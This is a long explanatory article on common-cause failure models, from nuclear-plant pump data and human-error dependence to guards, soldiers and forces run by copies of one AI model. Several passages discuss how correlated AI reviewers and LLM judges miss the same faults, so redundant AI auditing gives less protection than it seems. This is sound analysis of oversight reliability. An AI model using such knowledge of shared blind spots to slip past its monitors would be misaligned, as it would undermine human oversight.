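# Common-cause failure models applied to human and automated security forces

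## What a common-cause failure is and how dependence is measured

A common-cause failure occurs when two or more members of a group fail within a short time because of one shared cause. The term is used in reliability engineering, which estimates how often equipment breaks down. Engineers have measured such failures since the 1970s, notably in the pumps and generators of nuclear plants, because a spare pump adds little protection if whatever stops the first pump also stops the spare.

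Security forces depend on spares too. An employer who posts three guards at a gate that one could hold has two spares, and a government with several regiments near its capital can call on another if one refuses to march. Some forces now consist of weapons, vehicles or agents directed by copies of the same program or AI model. In both kinds of force, the extra members are useful only to the extent that they fail independently. Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other.

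### Three guards and the beta factor

Suppose each of three guards fails on one occasion in 100. A failure is anything their employer would count as one, such as sleeping on duty or opening the gate to the wrong person. If the guards fail independently, the probability that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

Now let one in 20 of each guard's failures come from something that takes down the whole shift, a forged order or a bad meal. Engineers call that share the beta factor, β, and here β = 0.05. Write Q for the probability that a given guard fails. Q splits into (1−β)Q, for failures peculiar to that guard, and βQ, for failures from the shared cause. All n guards fail if the shared cause strikes or if n separate failures happen to coincide, so

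P(all n fail) = ((1−β)Q)^n + βQ

For the three guards the coincidence term is 0.0095³, a little under one in a million. The shared term is 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000. The total is about 500 times the figure for independent guards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared term. (The sum ignores a small overlap between the two terms, which at these rates is far too small to matter.)

Adding guards beyond the second barely reduces the rate at which all of them fail. If guards failed independently, each added guard would cut that rate a hundredfold. With β = 0.05, two guards both fail on 5.9 occasions in 10,000, while three or ten guards all fail on 5.0, because the rate cannot fall below βQ.

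A guard whom the shared cause cannot reach adds more protection than another guard from the same shift. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) extends the beta factor from machinery to the auditing of AI systems. It proves that however many reviewers share their components with the system under review, the chance that a fault escapes them all never drops below the probability of the shared cause, and that a single reviewer who shares nothing can do better than all of them together. At the gate, adding a fourth guard from the same shift leaves the all-fail rate at 5 in 10,000, while adding one with separate meals and separate orders lowers it to 5 in a million. Two guards with nothing in common fail together once in 10,000, less often than any number of guards on the same shift. Such guards are hard to find, though. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede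 the same of their reviewers, since people and programs that share no component can still fail on the same hard cases.

One β usually covers several causes. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's model, each shared component has its own probability of causing a joint failure, and the chance that at least one does so is one minus the product of the chances that each does not. If the guards' common radio net disables them all on 2 occasions in 10,000 and their common commander does so on 3 in 10,000, the two together account for about 5 in 10,000, the figure in the example. This calculation assumes that the causes act independently of each other, and Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge that nobody can yet estimate the separate rates for AI systems.

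The value 0.05 is an illustration, but it is also the top of the range that Ghanem and Al-Bander say is expected under IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, for deliberately diverse programmable equipment (0.005 to 0.05). That range is not evidence about people. The beta factor also treats every shared cause as a lethal shock, one that makes every exposed member fail. Many shocks make only some members fail, and engineers later devised the alpha factor to account for these. It is the share of failure events in which exactly k members fail.

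### Pairwise correlation

To compute β an analyst has to know why each failure happened. Often the record shows only who failed and when. The usual measure is then the pairwise correlation, ρ. Score each guard 1 on the occasions when the guard fails and 0 on the others, and ρ is the correlation between two guards' columns of scores. If both guards fail with probability Q,

ρ = (P(both fail) − Q²) / (Q(1−Q))

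The numerator is the excess of joint failures over what chance would produce. It is zero when the guards fail independently, and ρ reaches 1 when they always fail or succeed together. Rearranging the formula gives P(both fail) = Q² + ρQ(1−Q), which rises linearly from Q² at ρ = 0 to Q at ρ = 1, where the second guard adds no protection.

ρ and β measure related things, and the beta-factor model links them exactly. Let s = βQ be the probability that the shared cause strikes, and let q be the chance that a guard fails when it does not. A guard succeeds only by escaping both, so 1−Q = (1−s)(1−q). Both guards fail with probability s + (1−s)q². Subtracting Q² from that leaves s(1−s)(1−q)², and dividing by Q(1−Q), which equals Q(1−s)(1−q), leaves s(1−q)/Q. Since s/Q is β,

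ρ = β(1−q)

For the three guards, q is about 0.0095, so ρ is 0.0495, practically the same as the β of 0.05. The two differ more when failures are common. If members fail half the time even when no shared cause is at work, ρ is half of β. This matters for security forces because some failures that interest a government, such as a refusal to fire on a crowd, may be common.

Pairwise correlation does not determine how often a whole group fails. Ghanem and Al-Bander show this with an example they credit to Toeda, in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the misses correlate at about 0.44. If a shared shock causes the correlation, 4.65% of faults get past a group of three reviewers and 4.64% get past a group of nine. The same miss rate and correlation can also arise without a shared shock, if faults vary in difficulty and some are hard for every reviewer. In that case, 3.20% of faults get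 past three reviewers, 0.94% get past nine, and the figure keeps falling as reviewers join.

Data on how often pairs of guards fail together can't distinguish a forged order that no guard can resist from a foggy night on which each guard is merely more likely to miss an intruder. Adding guards helps on the foggy night but not against the forged order. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore treat the shock model's floor, the probability of total failure that remains however many guards are added, as the highest one consistent with the pairwise data, and say that measuring the floor requires data on groups of at least three.

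*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses a third model for groups of AI agents. With probability ρ, all members do the same thing, right or wrong; otherwise, each acts independently. For the same reviewers, this model gives a joint miss rate of 4.4% for three. Anyone who derives an all-fail rate from a pairwise correlation is assuming one of these models, even if they don't say so.

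### The effective number

Correlation also lowers the amount of information in a group. The effective number is the number of independent members that would give as much information as n correlated ones:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

The formula for the effective number of independent members, n/(1 + (n−1)ρ), comes from survey sampling, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) credits it to Kish's work of 1965. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and a correlation of ρ between the scores multiplies the result by 1 + (n−1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent scores whose average would have the same variance. It approaches 1/ρ as members join, so at ρ = 0.5 a force of any size is equivalent to fewer than two independent members.

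AI research provides worked examples, because researchers often use language models to judge text and can check the verdicts against known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a panel of nine such judges whose errors had a mean pairwise correlation of 0.391. The formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 independent judges. Correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so a single average is a simplification, but a second method that does not rely on it gave 2.16. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

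The discount for dependence applies to agreement as much as to error. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), a unanimous verdict from ten judges carried only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges would provide. Matching reports of a quiet night from ten sentries should also be discounted if the sentries share a post or a habit of copying the log. Across 68 subsets of at least five judges, the mean correlation lay between 0.13 and 0.28. Adding more similar judges could therefore never raise the effective number above about 7.7 at the lowest correlation or 3.6 at the highest.

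The effective number is a poor guide to how often a whole group fails together. The three guards, with ρ = 0.0495, count as 2.73 independent guards, but all three fail together 500 times as often as independent guards would. Using 2.73 as the exponent in the independent formula gives a joint failure probability of 3.5 in a million, roughly 140 times too low. The effective number measures how well a group averages out its errors, but security at a gate depends on the chance that all the guards fail at once. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* adds that the formula gives the variance ratio for raw errors only if all members' errors have equal variance. A group that mixes reliable guards with poor ones does not meet this condition.

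### Forces that need only some of their members

The three guards hold the gate if any one of them does the job, but other tasks need more than one guard. Engineers describe both cases with the "k out of n" system, which works if at least k of its n components work. A security force fits this description because it carries out an order if enough of its units obey. The value of k determines how much dependence matters to whoever gives the order, as the three-member case shows when each member refuses with probability 0.01.

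| Units that must obey | The order fails if | Per million orders, independent | Per million orders, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | all three refuse | 1 | 501 |
| 2 of 3 | two or more refuse | 298 | 769 |
| 3 of 3 | any one refuses | 29,701 | 28,730 |

Dependence greatly increases failures when only one of the three units must obey. When two must obey, dependence multiplies failures by about 2.6. When all three must obey, it slightly reduces them, because refusals that happen together spoil fewer orders than the same number spread over many occasions.

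*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) adapts the beta factor to groups whose members are not equally reliable, as is usually the case. Three language models of very different quality read the hazard codes of nine chemicals from official pages, and the system kept each code that a majority of the models reported. On the harder chemicals, the best model made no errors in 70 runs and the worst made 30. Because a cause that makes all three models fail must also make the best one fail, the paper defines the shared part as a fraction of the best model's failure probability. Raising that fraction from 0 to 1 moved the upper estimate of the system's failure rate only from 6.1% to 7.1%, because the best model rarely failed. Letting the vote-counting step fail 5% of the time, with no shared cause, raised the estimated range from 3.5–6.1% to 8.3–10.8%. The test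 was small, but a security force also has a step that everything passes through, the headquarters or network that carries the order, and adding units does not protect it.

### Whose failure

So far, a failure has meant whatever the guards' employer dislikes. That definition doesn't work for soldiers and police, because a ruler and the public can disagree about what counts as a failure. If a ruler unlawfully orders a unit to shoot at peaceful protesters, the ruler counts refusal as a failure, while a public protected by law counts obedience as one.

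The choice of whether refusal or obedience counts as the failure changes β but not the pairwise correlation ρ. A β computed from refusals is the share of refusals that have a common cause, and it does not measure how much of the obedience has one. A rumour that stops a whole regiment from marching and a doctrine that keeps a whole regiment firing are separate causes, each with its own rate. Swapping the 0s and 1s in both columns leaves ρ unchanged. Whether correlation helps the public or the ruler still depends on how likely each unit is to refuse. Suppose that an unlawful order needs two of three units. If each unit would refuse with probability 0.2, the order goes through 90% of the time when the units decide independently and 80% of the time when they always act alike, so correlation protects the public a little. If each would refuse with probability 0.7, the order goes through 22% of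 the time with independent units and 30% of the time with identical ones, so correlation helps the ruler.

In Liu and colleagues' model, members can agree on the right act as readily as on the wrong one, so the same formula works whether failure is defined from the ruler's or the public's point of view. The beta-factor model includes a shared cause of failure but not of success, so an analyst who switches from counting refusal as failure to counting obedience as failure has to rebuild it from different records. A β of 0.05 for a regiment is therefore useless unless the analyst specifies which acts were counted as failures.

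### Shared cause and propagation

Members can also fail together through propagation, in which one failure leads to the next. In a shared-cause failure, a forged order reaches three guards by radio and each of them opens the gate. In propagation, one guard walks off, the second sees it and follows, and the third leaves rather than stay alone. A log that records only that three guards failed within ten minutes does not distinguish between the two.

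Shared causes and propagation need different remedies. Posting the guards out of sight of each other interrupts propagation but does not stop a forged order. A separate codeword for each guard might stop the forgery without improving morale. The distinction also matters when using the models above, which describe members who respond separately to something outside them. An analyst who fits ρ to a walkout will get a number for the dependence without learning how it arose. Liu and colleagues use one parameter for shared errors and another for the reliability of messages between agents.

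One event can be both a propagating failure and a common cause, at different points in a chain. Tunctürk and colleagues describe an AI agent that passes on a result that is wrong but well formed. The receiving agent may correct the error, repeat it or turn it into a new one, which is propagation from one stage to the next. If three copies of the receiving agent all use the faulty result, the error is also a shared cause, and a vote among them cannot remove it. A false intelligence report that headquarters passes to every patrol has the same structure.

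Planners tend to count people as separate checks, as when two officers must both sign or a second sentry watches the first, and to count copies of a program as one check however many machines run it. Both assumptions need measuring, from records of who failed, when, and why, because officers who trained in the same academy and answer to one commander have much in common, and copies of one model that receive different inputs may not all fail on the same occasion. Ghanem and Al-Bander's scheme for AI audits comes close to both assumptions. It treats a human who repeats a check as sharing no component with the AI system, though it allows that hard cases can make both fail. For an AI reviewer from the same model family, it sets the shared portion of misses at 0.90, a value Ghanem and Al-Bander declared and did not estimate.

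## Pumps and generators in American nuclear plants

Ghanem and Al-Bander declared the value of 0.90 for reviewers from one model family in place of a count of failures, which nobody has made. Nuclear engineers do have such a count for their equipment. American plants keep two or more copies of the pumps, valves and diesel generators that cool a reactor in an emergency, and they report the ones that fail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, pays Idaho National Laboratory to sort those reports into a database that goes back to 1980.

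### From one parameter to several

In 1975 the NRC published WASH-1400, a study of accident risk at American reactors. Its team knew that redundant equipment might fail together but had few records of how often this happened. In some cases they estimated the probability of joint failure as the geometric mean of a lower limit, the probability that all the components fail independently, and an upper limit, the probability that a single one fails. By this method, three guards who each fail once in 100 occasions would all fail together once in 10,000, regardless of what they had in common. Around the same time Karl Fleming, an engineer at General Atomic studying gas-cooled reactors, proposed the beta factor, which an analyst could estimate from recorded failures.

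Fleming's model has only one parameter for dependence because it treats every shared cause as a lethal shock. Plant records contradict this. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) gives figures for 1997 to 2020 that add up to 405 common-cause events, of which only 69 were complete. In a complete event, every component in the group fails outright at the same time from a clearly shared cause. The other 336 include events that left some components working and events in which the analysts were unsure about the timing or the cause.

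A hypothetical example shows what a single parameter misses. Suppose that plants have tried to start groups of three pumps 7,100 times and recorded 200 failure events. One pump failed in 190 of these events, two failed from a shared cause in 7, and all three failed from a shared cause in 3. That makes 190 + 14 + 9 = 213 pump failures in 21,300 attempts to start a pump, so Q is 0.01, as it was for the three guards.

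Nine of the 213 pump failures came from a cause that disabled the whole group, so β is 9/213, or 0.042, and the beta-factor model correctly gives an all-fail rate of 4.2 in 10,000. But the model leaves out the seven double failures. It predicts that two or more pumps will fail on about 7 occasions in 10,000, while the counts imply about 16, including coincidental separate failures, so it understates the risk for a plant that needs two of its three pumps. An analyst could instead treat all 23 shared failures as if they had struck the whole group. β then rises to 0.108, and the all-fail rate comes out at more than two and a half times the correct rate, which overstates the risk for a plant that needs only one pump.

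In the 1980s engineers added parameters. The Multiple Greek Letter model gives a group of three a β and a γ. Its β is wider than Fleming's, and is written β_M here to keep the two apart: it is the share of a component's failures that at least one other component shares. γ is the share of those shared failures that reach the third component as well. If Q_k is the probability that a shared cause fails one particular set of k components and no others, then

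Q_1 = (1−β_M)Q

Q_2 = ½β_M(1−γ)Q

Q_3 = β_MγQ

The factor of one-half appears because a pump that fails in a pair may fail with either of the other two. For the invented counts, β_M is 23/213, or 0.108, and γ is 9/23, or 0.39. Their product is 0.042, which equals Fleming's β. A group of four requires a third parameter, δ, and each further component adds one more.

The letters are awkward to estimate, because they count failed components. Three pumps that stop together are one observation, and an analyst who enters them as three will think the evidence stronger than it is. Ali Mosleh and Nathan Siu, in 1987, proposed the alpha-factor model, which counts events. If n_k is the number of events in which exactly k of the m components failed, then

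α_k = n_k / Σn_j, with j running from 1 to m

For the invented counts, α_1 = 190/200 = 0.95, α_2 = 7/200 = 0.035, and α_3 = 3/200 = 0.015. Fleming's β is then 3α_3/(α_1 + 2α_2 + 3α_3), which again gives 0.042.

The two ways of counting are easy to confuse, so anyone who borrows a published β needs to know which one it is based on. Ma and Kvarfordt list Greek-letter values beside their alpha factors, and for groups of three these values fit β_M = α_2 + α_3 and γ = α_3/(α_2 + α_3). NRC guidance uses this conversion for plants that test their redundant pumps in turn rather than all at once. For the invented counts, the conversion gives a β of 0.05 and a γ of 0.30, whereas counting failed pumps gave 0.108 and 0.39.

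### Doubtful and partial events

It is seldom clear from real reports that two pumps out of three failed from one cause. A pump may have run badly without stopping, or the second may have failed some days after the first. The database manual, Wierman, Rasmuson and Mosleh's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007), is the reference for how analysts code such cases. They code each event as an impact vector, a row of numbers giving the chances that one, two or all three components failed. Three clear failures are coded as [0, 0, 1] and two as [0, 1, 0].

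Ma and Kvarfordt also give the vector [0.81, 0.18, 0.01] for an event that degraded components without clearly stopping them. These values follow if one pump failed outright and each of the other two had one chance in ten of failing when needed. The probability that neither would have failed is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the probability that both would have is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The event adds 0.18 to n_2 and 0.01 to n_3, so a hundred such events would add as much to n_3 as one complete failure.

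Analysts record their doubts about timing and cause as fractions of events. Suppose two pumps failed a week apart and the analyst sees an even chance that they shared a cause. The analyst records half a double failure and, for the other possibility, half of two single failures, which is one single failure. These fractions let the analyst use ambiguous evidence without treating it as clear, but someone still has to choose them, and when there are few events a single choice can change the estimate.

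Plants also differ in how many copies of a pump or generator they keep, so analysts rescale each event to the size of group they want to study. The database holds one common-cause event from 2006 to 2020 in which emergency diesel generators failed to start. For a group of two, it counts as one double failure. For a group of three, Ma and Kvarfordt enter it as half a double failure and half a triple one, because they assume the cause would have reached a third generator half the time. For a group of eight, the chance that all of them would have failed is 0.0156, or one half to the sixth power. The assumption of one half dates from 2003. Analysts previously used 0.85, which they came to regard as very conservative.

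### Starting from a generic prior

One event is too few for a reliable estimate by division alone. The analysts therefore start with a prior, the distribution of α across many kinds of equipment, and update it with the counts for the equipment being studied. The generic prior for α_2 in a group of two has the same effect as a record of 0.4685 shared events and 22.41 single failures. Its mean is 0.4685/(0.4685 + 22.41), or 0.0205.

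Updating means adding the new counts to the old ones. The diesel generators had 1 shared event and 153.4 single failures (the fraction comes from scoring doubtful cases). The total is 1.4685 shared events and 175.8 single ones, so α_2 is 0.0083. Division without the prior would have given 1/154.4, or 0.0065. The same sum, done for equipment with less of a record, shows how much the prior can contribute:

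| Equipment, in groups of two | Single failures | Shared events | α_2 without the prior | α_2 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data at all | 0 | 0 | none | 0.0205 |
| Containment vacuum breakers failing to open | 6.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.0161 |
| High-voltage circuit breakers failing to close | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0059 |
| Diesel generators failing to start | 153.4 | 1 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |

The circuit breakers have a lower estimated α_2 than the generators. No one has observed two breakers failing from one cause, so each single failure lowers the estimate, but the prior keeps it above zero.

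The choice of single failures therefore matters, as a mistake in the first edition of the 2020 estimates shows. The analysts included 60 start failures of steam-driven feedwater pumps, none from a shared event, and obtained an α_2 of 0.0057. But most of the plants had only one such pump, which cannot fail jointly with another, so its failures provide no evidence about dependence. When the analysts kept only the five plants with two or more pumps, no failures remained, and α_2 returned to the prior's value of 0.0205, more than three and a half times the first figure.

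The analysts built the prior from events of 1997 to 2015 and then updated it with events of 2006 to 2020, so they counted ten years of experience twice. The prior also pools different kinds of equipment. *Developing Component-Specific Prior Distributions for Common Cause Failure Alpha Factors* (Zhang, Atwood and Ma, 2023) derives separate priors for pumps, valves, strainers, generators and all other equipment. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these with the generic prior. The means for pumps and generators are about 40–70% lower, those for valves 20–100% higher, and those for strainers, which keep debris out of the cooling water, two to three times higher. Ma and colleagues recommend that the NRC replace the generic values with the component-specific ones. If dependence differs this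 much between kinds of equipment in one industry, a figure from pumps is a poor first guess for a police force.

### Fewer events each year

Common-cause events have become rare in American plants. Ma and Kvarfordt give these counts:

| Period | Common-cause events | Per year | Complete events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997–2001 | 164 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 2002–2006 | 106 | 21.2 | 23 |
| 2007–2011 | 78 | 15.6 | 14 |
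| 2012–2016 | 44 | 8.8 | 5 |
| 2017–2020 | 13 | 3.3 | 2 |

The last period is a year shorter than the others, but the yearly rate still fell tenfold. Joint failures can become rarer without equipment becoming more independent, because α stays the same if single failures fall just as fast. Here α also fell, with the mean of the generic prior for a group of two dropping from 0.0407, based on data from 1991 to 2005, to 0.0205, based on data from 1997 to 2015.

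Dependence in this industry changes over time. In the 2000s the analysts moved the starting date of their data three times, to 1985, then 1991, then 1997, because the early years had far more events than recent ones. The 2020 estimates use only the latest fifteen years, which keeps the figures current but makes them harder to estimate. Ma and colleagues expect the work to become "more and more difficult due to the lack of failure data" and think that a new method may be necessary. One remedy is to pool records across countries, as several have done since 1994 through a project described in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ICDE Project Report* (2025).

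Ma and colleagues planned to release the next American update in 2026, using data from 2011 to 2025. As of early October 2026, it does not seem to have come out. Idaho National Laboratory's results page, *CCF Parameter Estimates*, was last revised in 2024 and lists the 2020 set as current.

### Estimates by cause

When a plant breaks a rule, the NRC estimates how far the lapse raised the risk of an accident. Industry objected to the use of ordinary alpha factors here. If a pump failed because of flooding, plant owners argued, the estimate should not include the chance that bad maintenance would have stopped its partner as well. The causal alpha-factor model answers this by sorting failure events into five groups of causes (component, design, environment, human and other) and computing a separate α for each. For cause i,

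α_k,i = n_k,i / Σn_j,i

The overall α_k is the average of the cause-specific values, each weighted by its cause's share of all failure events, so a single cause can have a larger α_k than all causes together. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, α_2 is 0.0107 overall, 0.0347 for environmental causes, 0.0194 for human causes and 0.0152 for design causes. When heat, debris or flooding keeps a pump from starting, its partner is about three times as likely to have failed too as it is after an average failure.

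The 0.0347 estimate should be treated with caution, though, because these pumps had only four recorded common-cause events in fifteen years, and the model divides them among five causes. Much of each estimate must therefore come from the causal prior. For environmental causes, that prior is already two to three times the generic one.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, raise several further objections. They work for EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, and for the reactor builder Westinghouse, so they write from the perspective of the industry that the NRC's estimates affect. They note that the database allows only one cause per event, and repeat an example from the manual in which a pump fails because of high humidity. A steam leak made the room humid, but the moisture got in because maintenance staff had not sealed the control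 cabinet. An analyst has to choose between environment and human error, and either choice leaves out the other cause. Analysts' choices are also inconsistent. They attributed one common-cause event to a manufacturing error, but the separate record for one of the three failed components gives the cause as age or wear.

Wishart and colleagues' most serious objection is that many of the causal estimates are imprecise. An error factor is the upper end of an estimate's range divided by its middle value. About a quarter of the causal estimates have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every estimate with an error factor above 20. Ma and colleagues, who work on the model, also prefer the component-specific estimates for now and say that the NRC plans no more research on the causal ones.

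The database has 437.6 single failures whose cause nobody identified and only 2 such common-cause events. Wishart and colleagues think this is more likely because analysts look harder for a cause when several components fail at once than because unexplained failures almost always happen alone. Their complaint also matters beyond nuclear plants.

### Checklists in place of data

Many industries have no failure database. IEC 61508-6, the part of the electronic-safety standard that contains worked guidance, gives them a checklist. Engineers earn points for measures such as separate cable routes, different technologies in different channels, trained maintenance staff and tests under heat and vibration, then look up β for their total. A programmable controller that scores 120 or more gets 0.5%, and one that scores below 45 gets 5%. For sensors and valves, the figures are 1% and 10%. The 2010 edition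 also halves β for a group of three that needs only one working member, which partly corrects for causes that don't disable all three.

A checklist takes little effort and shows designers what to improve, but its output rests on judgements about how much each precaution is worth, and these have not been tested against failures in the plant itself. The standard's scale also stops at 10% and is meant for hardware, whereas identical software given the same wrong input may fail in every channel. The NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (June 2026) notes that traditional common-cause models leave out software or configuration errors that several digital channels share. It reports that Brookhaven National Laboratory searched plant reports from 2005 to 2016 and found 97 digital failures, 18 of them potential or confirmed common-cause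 events. This 19% ratio is not an alpha factor, because plants send these reports only for more serious events and some of the 18 were only potential common-cause events. It does suggest that digital failures are worth counting separately.

Ma and colleagues distinguish two ways in which digital equipment can fail together. Redundant copies of a program may all make the same mistake, which is an ordinary common-cause failure. Or one controller may fail and disable everything it directs. They would write this into the plant's risk model as an explicit dependence, without an α. A fleet of drones can have the first problem if each drone carries its own copy of the program, and the second if one server controls them all.

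### What carries over to a force

For each event, Ma and Kvarfordt record why a component failed (the cause) and why the failure also affected other components (the coupling factor). The distinction also works well for people. If a guard fails because of a bribe, the bribe is the cause, and the coupling factor is whatever gave the briber access to the whole shift.

Shared design is the most frequent coupling factor in the plant data, and its nearest counterparts in a security force are a common academy and doctrine, or a common program. Maintenance comes second. In a human unit it corresponds to supervision, pay and rest, which one negligent commander can spoil for everybody. Shared procedure matters in a different way, because a faulty standing order makes the members who follow it most faithfully fail together. Analysts of the plant data identified a change in maintenance as a defence more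 often than diversity of equipment. A government that splits its guards between rival services, but leaves one paymaster late with everybody's wages, would be neglecting the more common remedy.

Environmental causes of common failure also apply to security forces. Between 2006 and 2020, extreme environmental stress, such as debris choking a water intake, produced 21 common-cause events and 63.6 single failures. Wishart and colleagues put α_2 for this cause at 0.219, ten times the generic prior. They argue that analysts should not treat these as random failures, because the storm that blocks the intake is often the same event that shuts the plant down and creates the need for cooling. Similarly, an uprising creates the need for troops and also gives them a reason to refuse orders, so a refusal rate taken from quiet years, when nobody ordered them to do anything hard, will be too low for an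 uprising.

Other parts of the method depend on features that a force lacks. A plant has a known, fixed number of generators. If one company of soldiers refuses orders, that may be a total failure if the group is the company, or a partial failure if the group is a battalion of four companies, and α changes with the choice. Defining the group is also a problem in plants. Analysts count joint failures within one reactor unit, and Ma and colleagues report a plan to study failures that cross between units on one site, where they expect the coupling to be weaker. Extending the model to larger groups of soldiers by assuming that each extra member fails half the time would be a guess, with no data on soldiers to support it.

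Security forces also lack an agreed definition of failure. Everyone agrees that a pump that does not start has failed, but plants have marginal cases too. Of the 164 common-cause events that Wishart and colleagues count for 2006 to 2020 (coincidentally the same total as for 1997–2001), 53 involved valves and instruments whose settings had drifted out of tolerance. The published estimates leave these out. There is more disagreement about soldiers, because a ruler may count an act as a failure when a public protected by law counts it as a success, or the reverse.

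Alpha factors do have the advantage of requiring only records of failures, which armies and police forces are more likely to have than records of successes. But the records must include failures by one person as reliably as failures by many. If half of the single failures in the invented pump record had gone unreported, α_3 would have been estimated at 3/105, or 0.029, nearly double the true 0.015. An army will produce the same error if it holds an inquiry when a company refuses an order but quietly transfers a soldier who refuses alone.

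## Control-room operators who repeat or miss each other's errors

The plant database has a category for failures that people cause, such as a maintenance mistake that disables two pumps at once. But it records equipment failures, so it can't show how often operators err or how often a colleague catches the error. Analysts estimate those rates through human reliability analysis, which assigns a probability of error to each task. Boring (2015), in *A dynamic approach to modeling dependence between Human Failure Events*, describes how analysts group a crew's actions on one system into a "human failure event" and enter its probability in the same risk model as the pump failures.

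Suppose an operator leaves a valve in the wrong position once in 1,000 occasions, and a checker misses one wrongly positioned valve in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will fail on one occasion in a million. But if both read the same ambiguous line in a procedure, or both are at the end of a night shift, the checker is more likely to miss the errors that the operator makes. The chance that both fail therefore depends on the checker's miss rate on the valves the operator got wrong, which can be far higher than the checker's overall miss rate.

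### Five levels of dependence

Most methods for adjusting the second rate go back to the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a handbook that Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann wrote for the NRC in 1983. The analyst starts with k, the probability that a person gets the second task wrong when nothing links it to the first. The analyst then judges how close the two tasks are in time, place and function, and picks one of five levels. Each level has an equation for the probability of a second error after a first:

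| Level of dependence | Second error, given a first | With k = 0.001 | Both errors, per million occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.001 | 1 |
| Low | (1+19k)/20 | 0.051 | 51 |
| Moderate | (1+6k)/7 | 0.144 | 144 |
| High | (1+k)/2 | 0.5005 | 501 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the first error also has a probability of 0.001. Even low dependence makes the second error about 50 times as likely, and the checker's skill then has little effect on that probability. If training cut k tenfold, to 0.0001, the probability of a second error would fall only from 0.051 to 0.050.

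Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five equations are one formula:

P(second error, given a first) = (a + (100−a)k)/100

The degree of dependence, a, is a percentage with values of 0, 5, 14.3, 50 and 100 for the five levels. When both tasks have the same error probability k, the probability of two errors is k² + (a/100)k(1−k), which is the formula for pairwise correlation with ρ = a/100. Choosing "low dependence" for two equally reliable people therefore means assuming ρ = 0.05.

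Swain and Guttmann gave no documented basis for these percentages and recommended that others revise them as data came in. Yang and Park note that analysts have applied them unchanged for more than four decades. According to Boring, Swain and Guttmann applied the THERP equations to subtasks within one human failure event, while later analysts apply them between events. He says this departs from the equations' original purpose but doesn't claim that it gives wrong answers.

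Some analysts apply a minimum to the joint probability of several human errors. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) found no consensus on how to set it. They think the minimum may originally have been recommended as a prompt to look again for a missed link between the errors, though analysts often treat it as an absolute limit. EPRI (2026) proposes a more explicit version, which divides each human failure into an independent part, a part for known links such as a common procedure, and a part for unknown links, which supplies the minimum. This resembles the beta-factor model.

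### An attempt to measure the percentages

Yang and Park's estimate of a needs only two counts. Let w be the number of trials in which the first action failed, and m the number in which both failed. Then m/w is the observed probability of a second error after a first, and solving the formula above for a gives

a = 100(m − wk)/(w(1−k))

Yang and Park used data that Idaho National Laboratory had collected with a simplified reactor simulator. Student operators followed a written procedure to raise the reactor's power from 2% to 50%. Yang and Park used students because professional operators rarely made errors on such a simple simulator. In July 2026 they presented results they called preliminary for eight pairs of steps. Each pair had 12 to 16 trials, each by a different student, and the estimates of a ranged from about 20% to 100%.

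Every estimate rests on one or two joint failures. For steps 4.4.1 and 4.4.2, one student in 16 failed the first step and also failed the second, which gives an a of 100%, but a single case is compatible with almost any true value. For steps 4.1 and 8.4, the published failure rate for the first step, 25%, would mean 3.75 students out of 15, so it seems to include a sixteenth student who had no result for the second step. The estimate should be 67% if that student was among the four who failed step 4.1 and 50% if not, rather than the published 53%.

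The choice of k matters more. Yang and Park set it at 0.001, a nominal value from SPAR-H, another NRC method, because they assumed that earlier errors had already affected every action in the experiment. But the first actions in their pairs failed in 6–33% of trials. If a step is hard enough that one student in five fails it, whatever happened before, we would expect one of five students who failed the previous step to fail this one too. The formula with k = 0.001 then gives a degree of dependence of 20%. One of the eight pairs has exactly these counts.

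For three pairs, the published figures also give the second step's own failure rate, which makes it possible to repeat the calculation with that rate as k:

| Steps | First step failed in | Both failed | a with k = 0.001 | a with the second step's own rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1, then 8.4 | 25% of trials | 2 trials | 53% | 30% |
| 5.2, then 6.3.1 | 13% | 1 | 53% | 46% |
| 6.3.1, then 6.3.2 | 13% | 2 | 100% | 100% |

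The right-hand figures may be too low, because the second step's overall failure rate includes any failures the first one caused. The last pair still shows a link after the change. The two students who failed step 6.3.1 seem to be the only ones who failed step 6.3.2, and if the failures were unrelated, this match would occur about once in 105 experiments.

Even a real link between errors may come from differences between students, not from the effect of the first error. If a quarter of students fail any step 60% of the time and the rest fail 5% of the time, with no step affecting the next, a student who has failed one step has a 49% chance of failing another, because that student is probably one of the weak ones. The formula gives 49% dependence when k is 0.001 and 37% when k is the true average failure rate.

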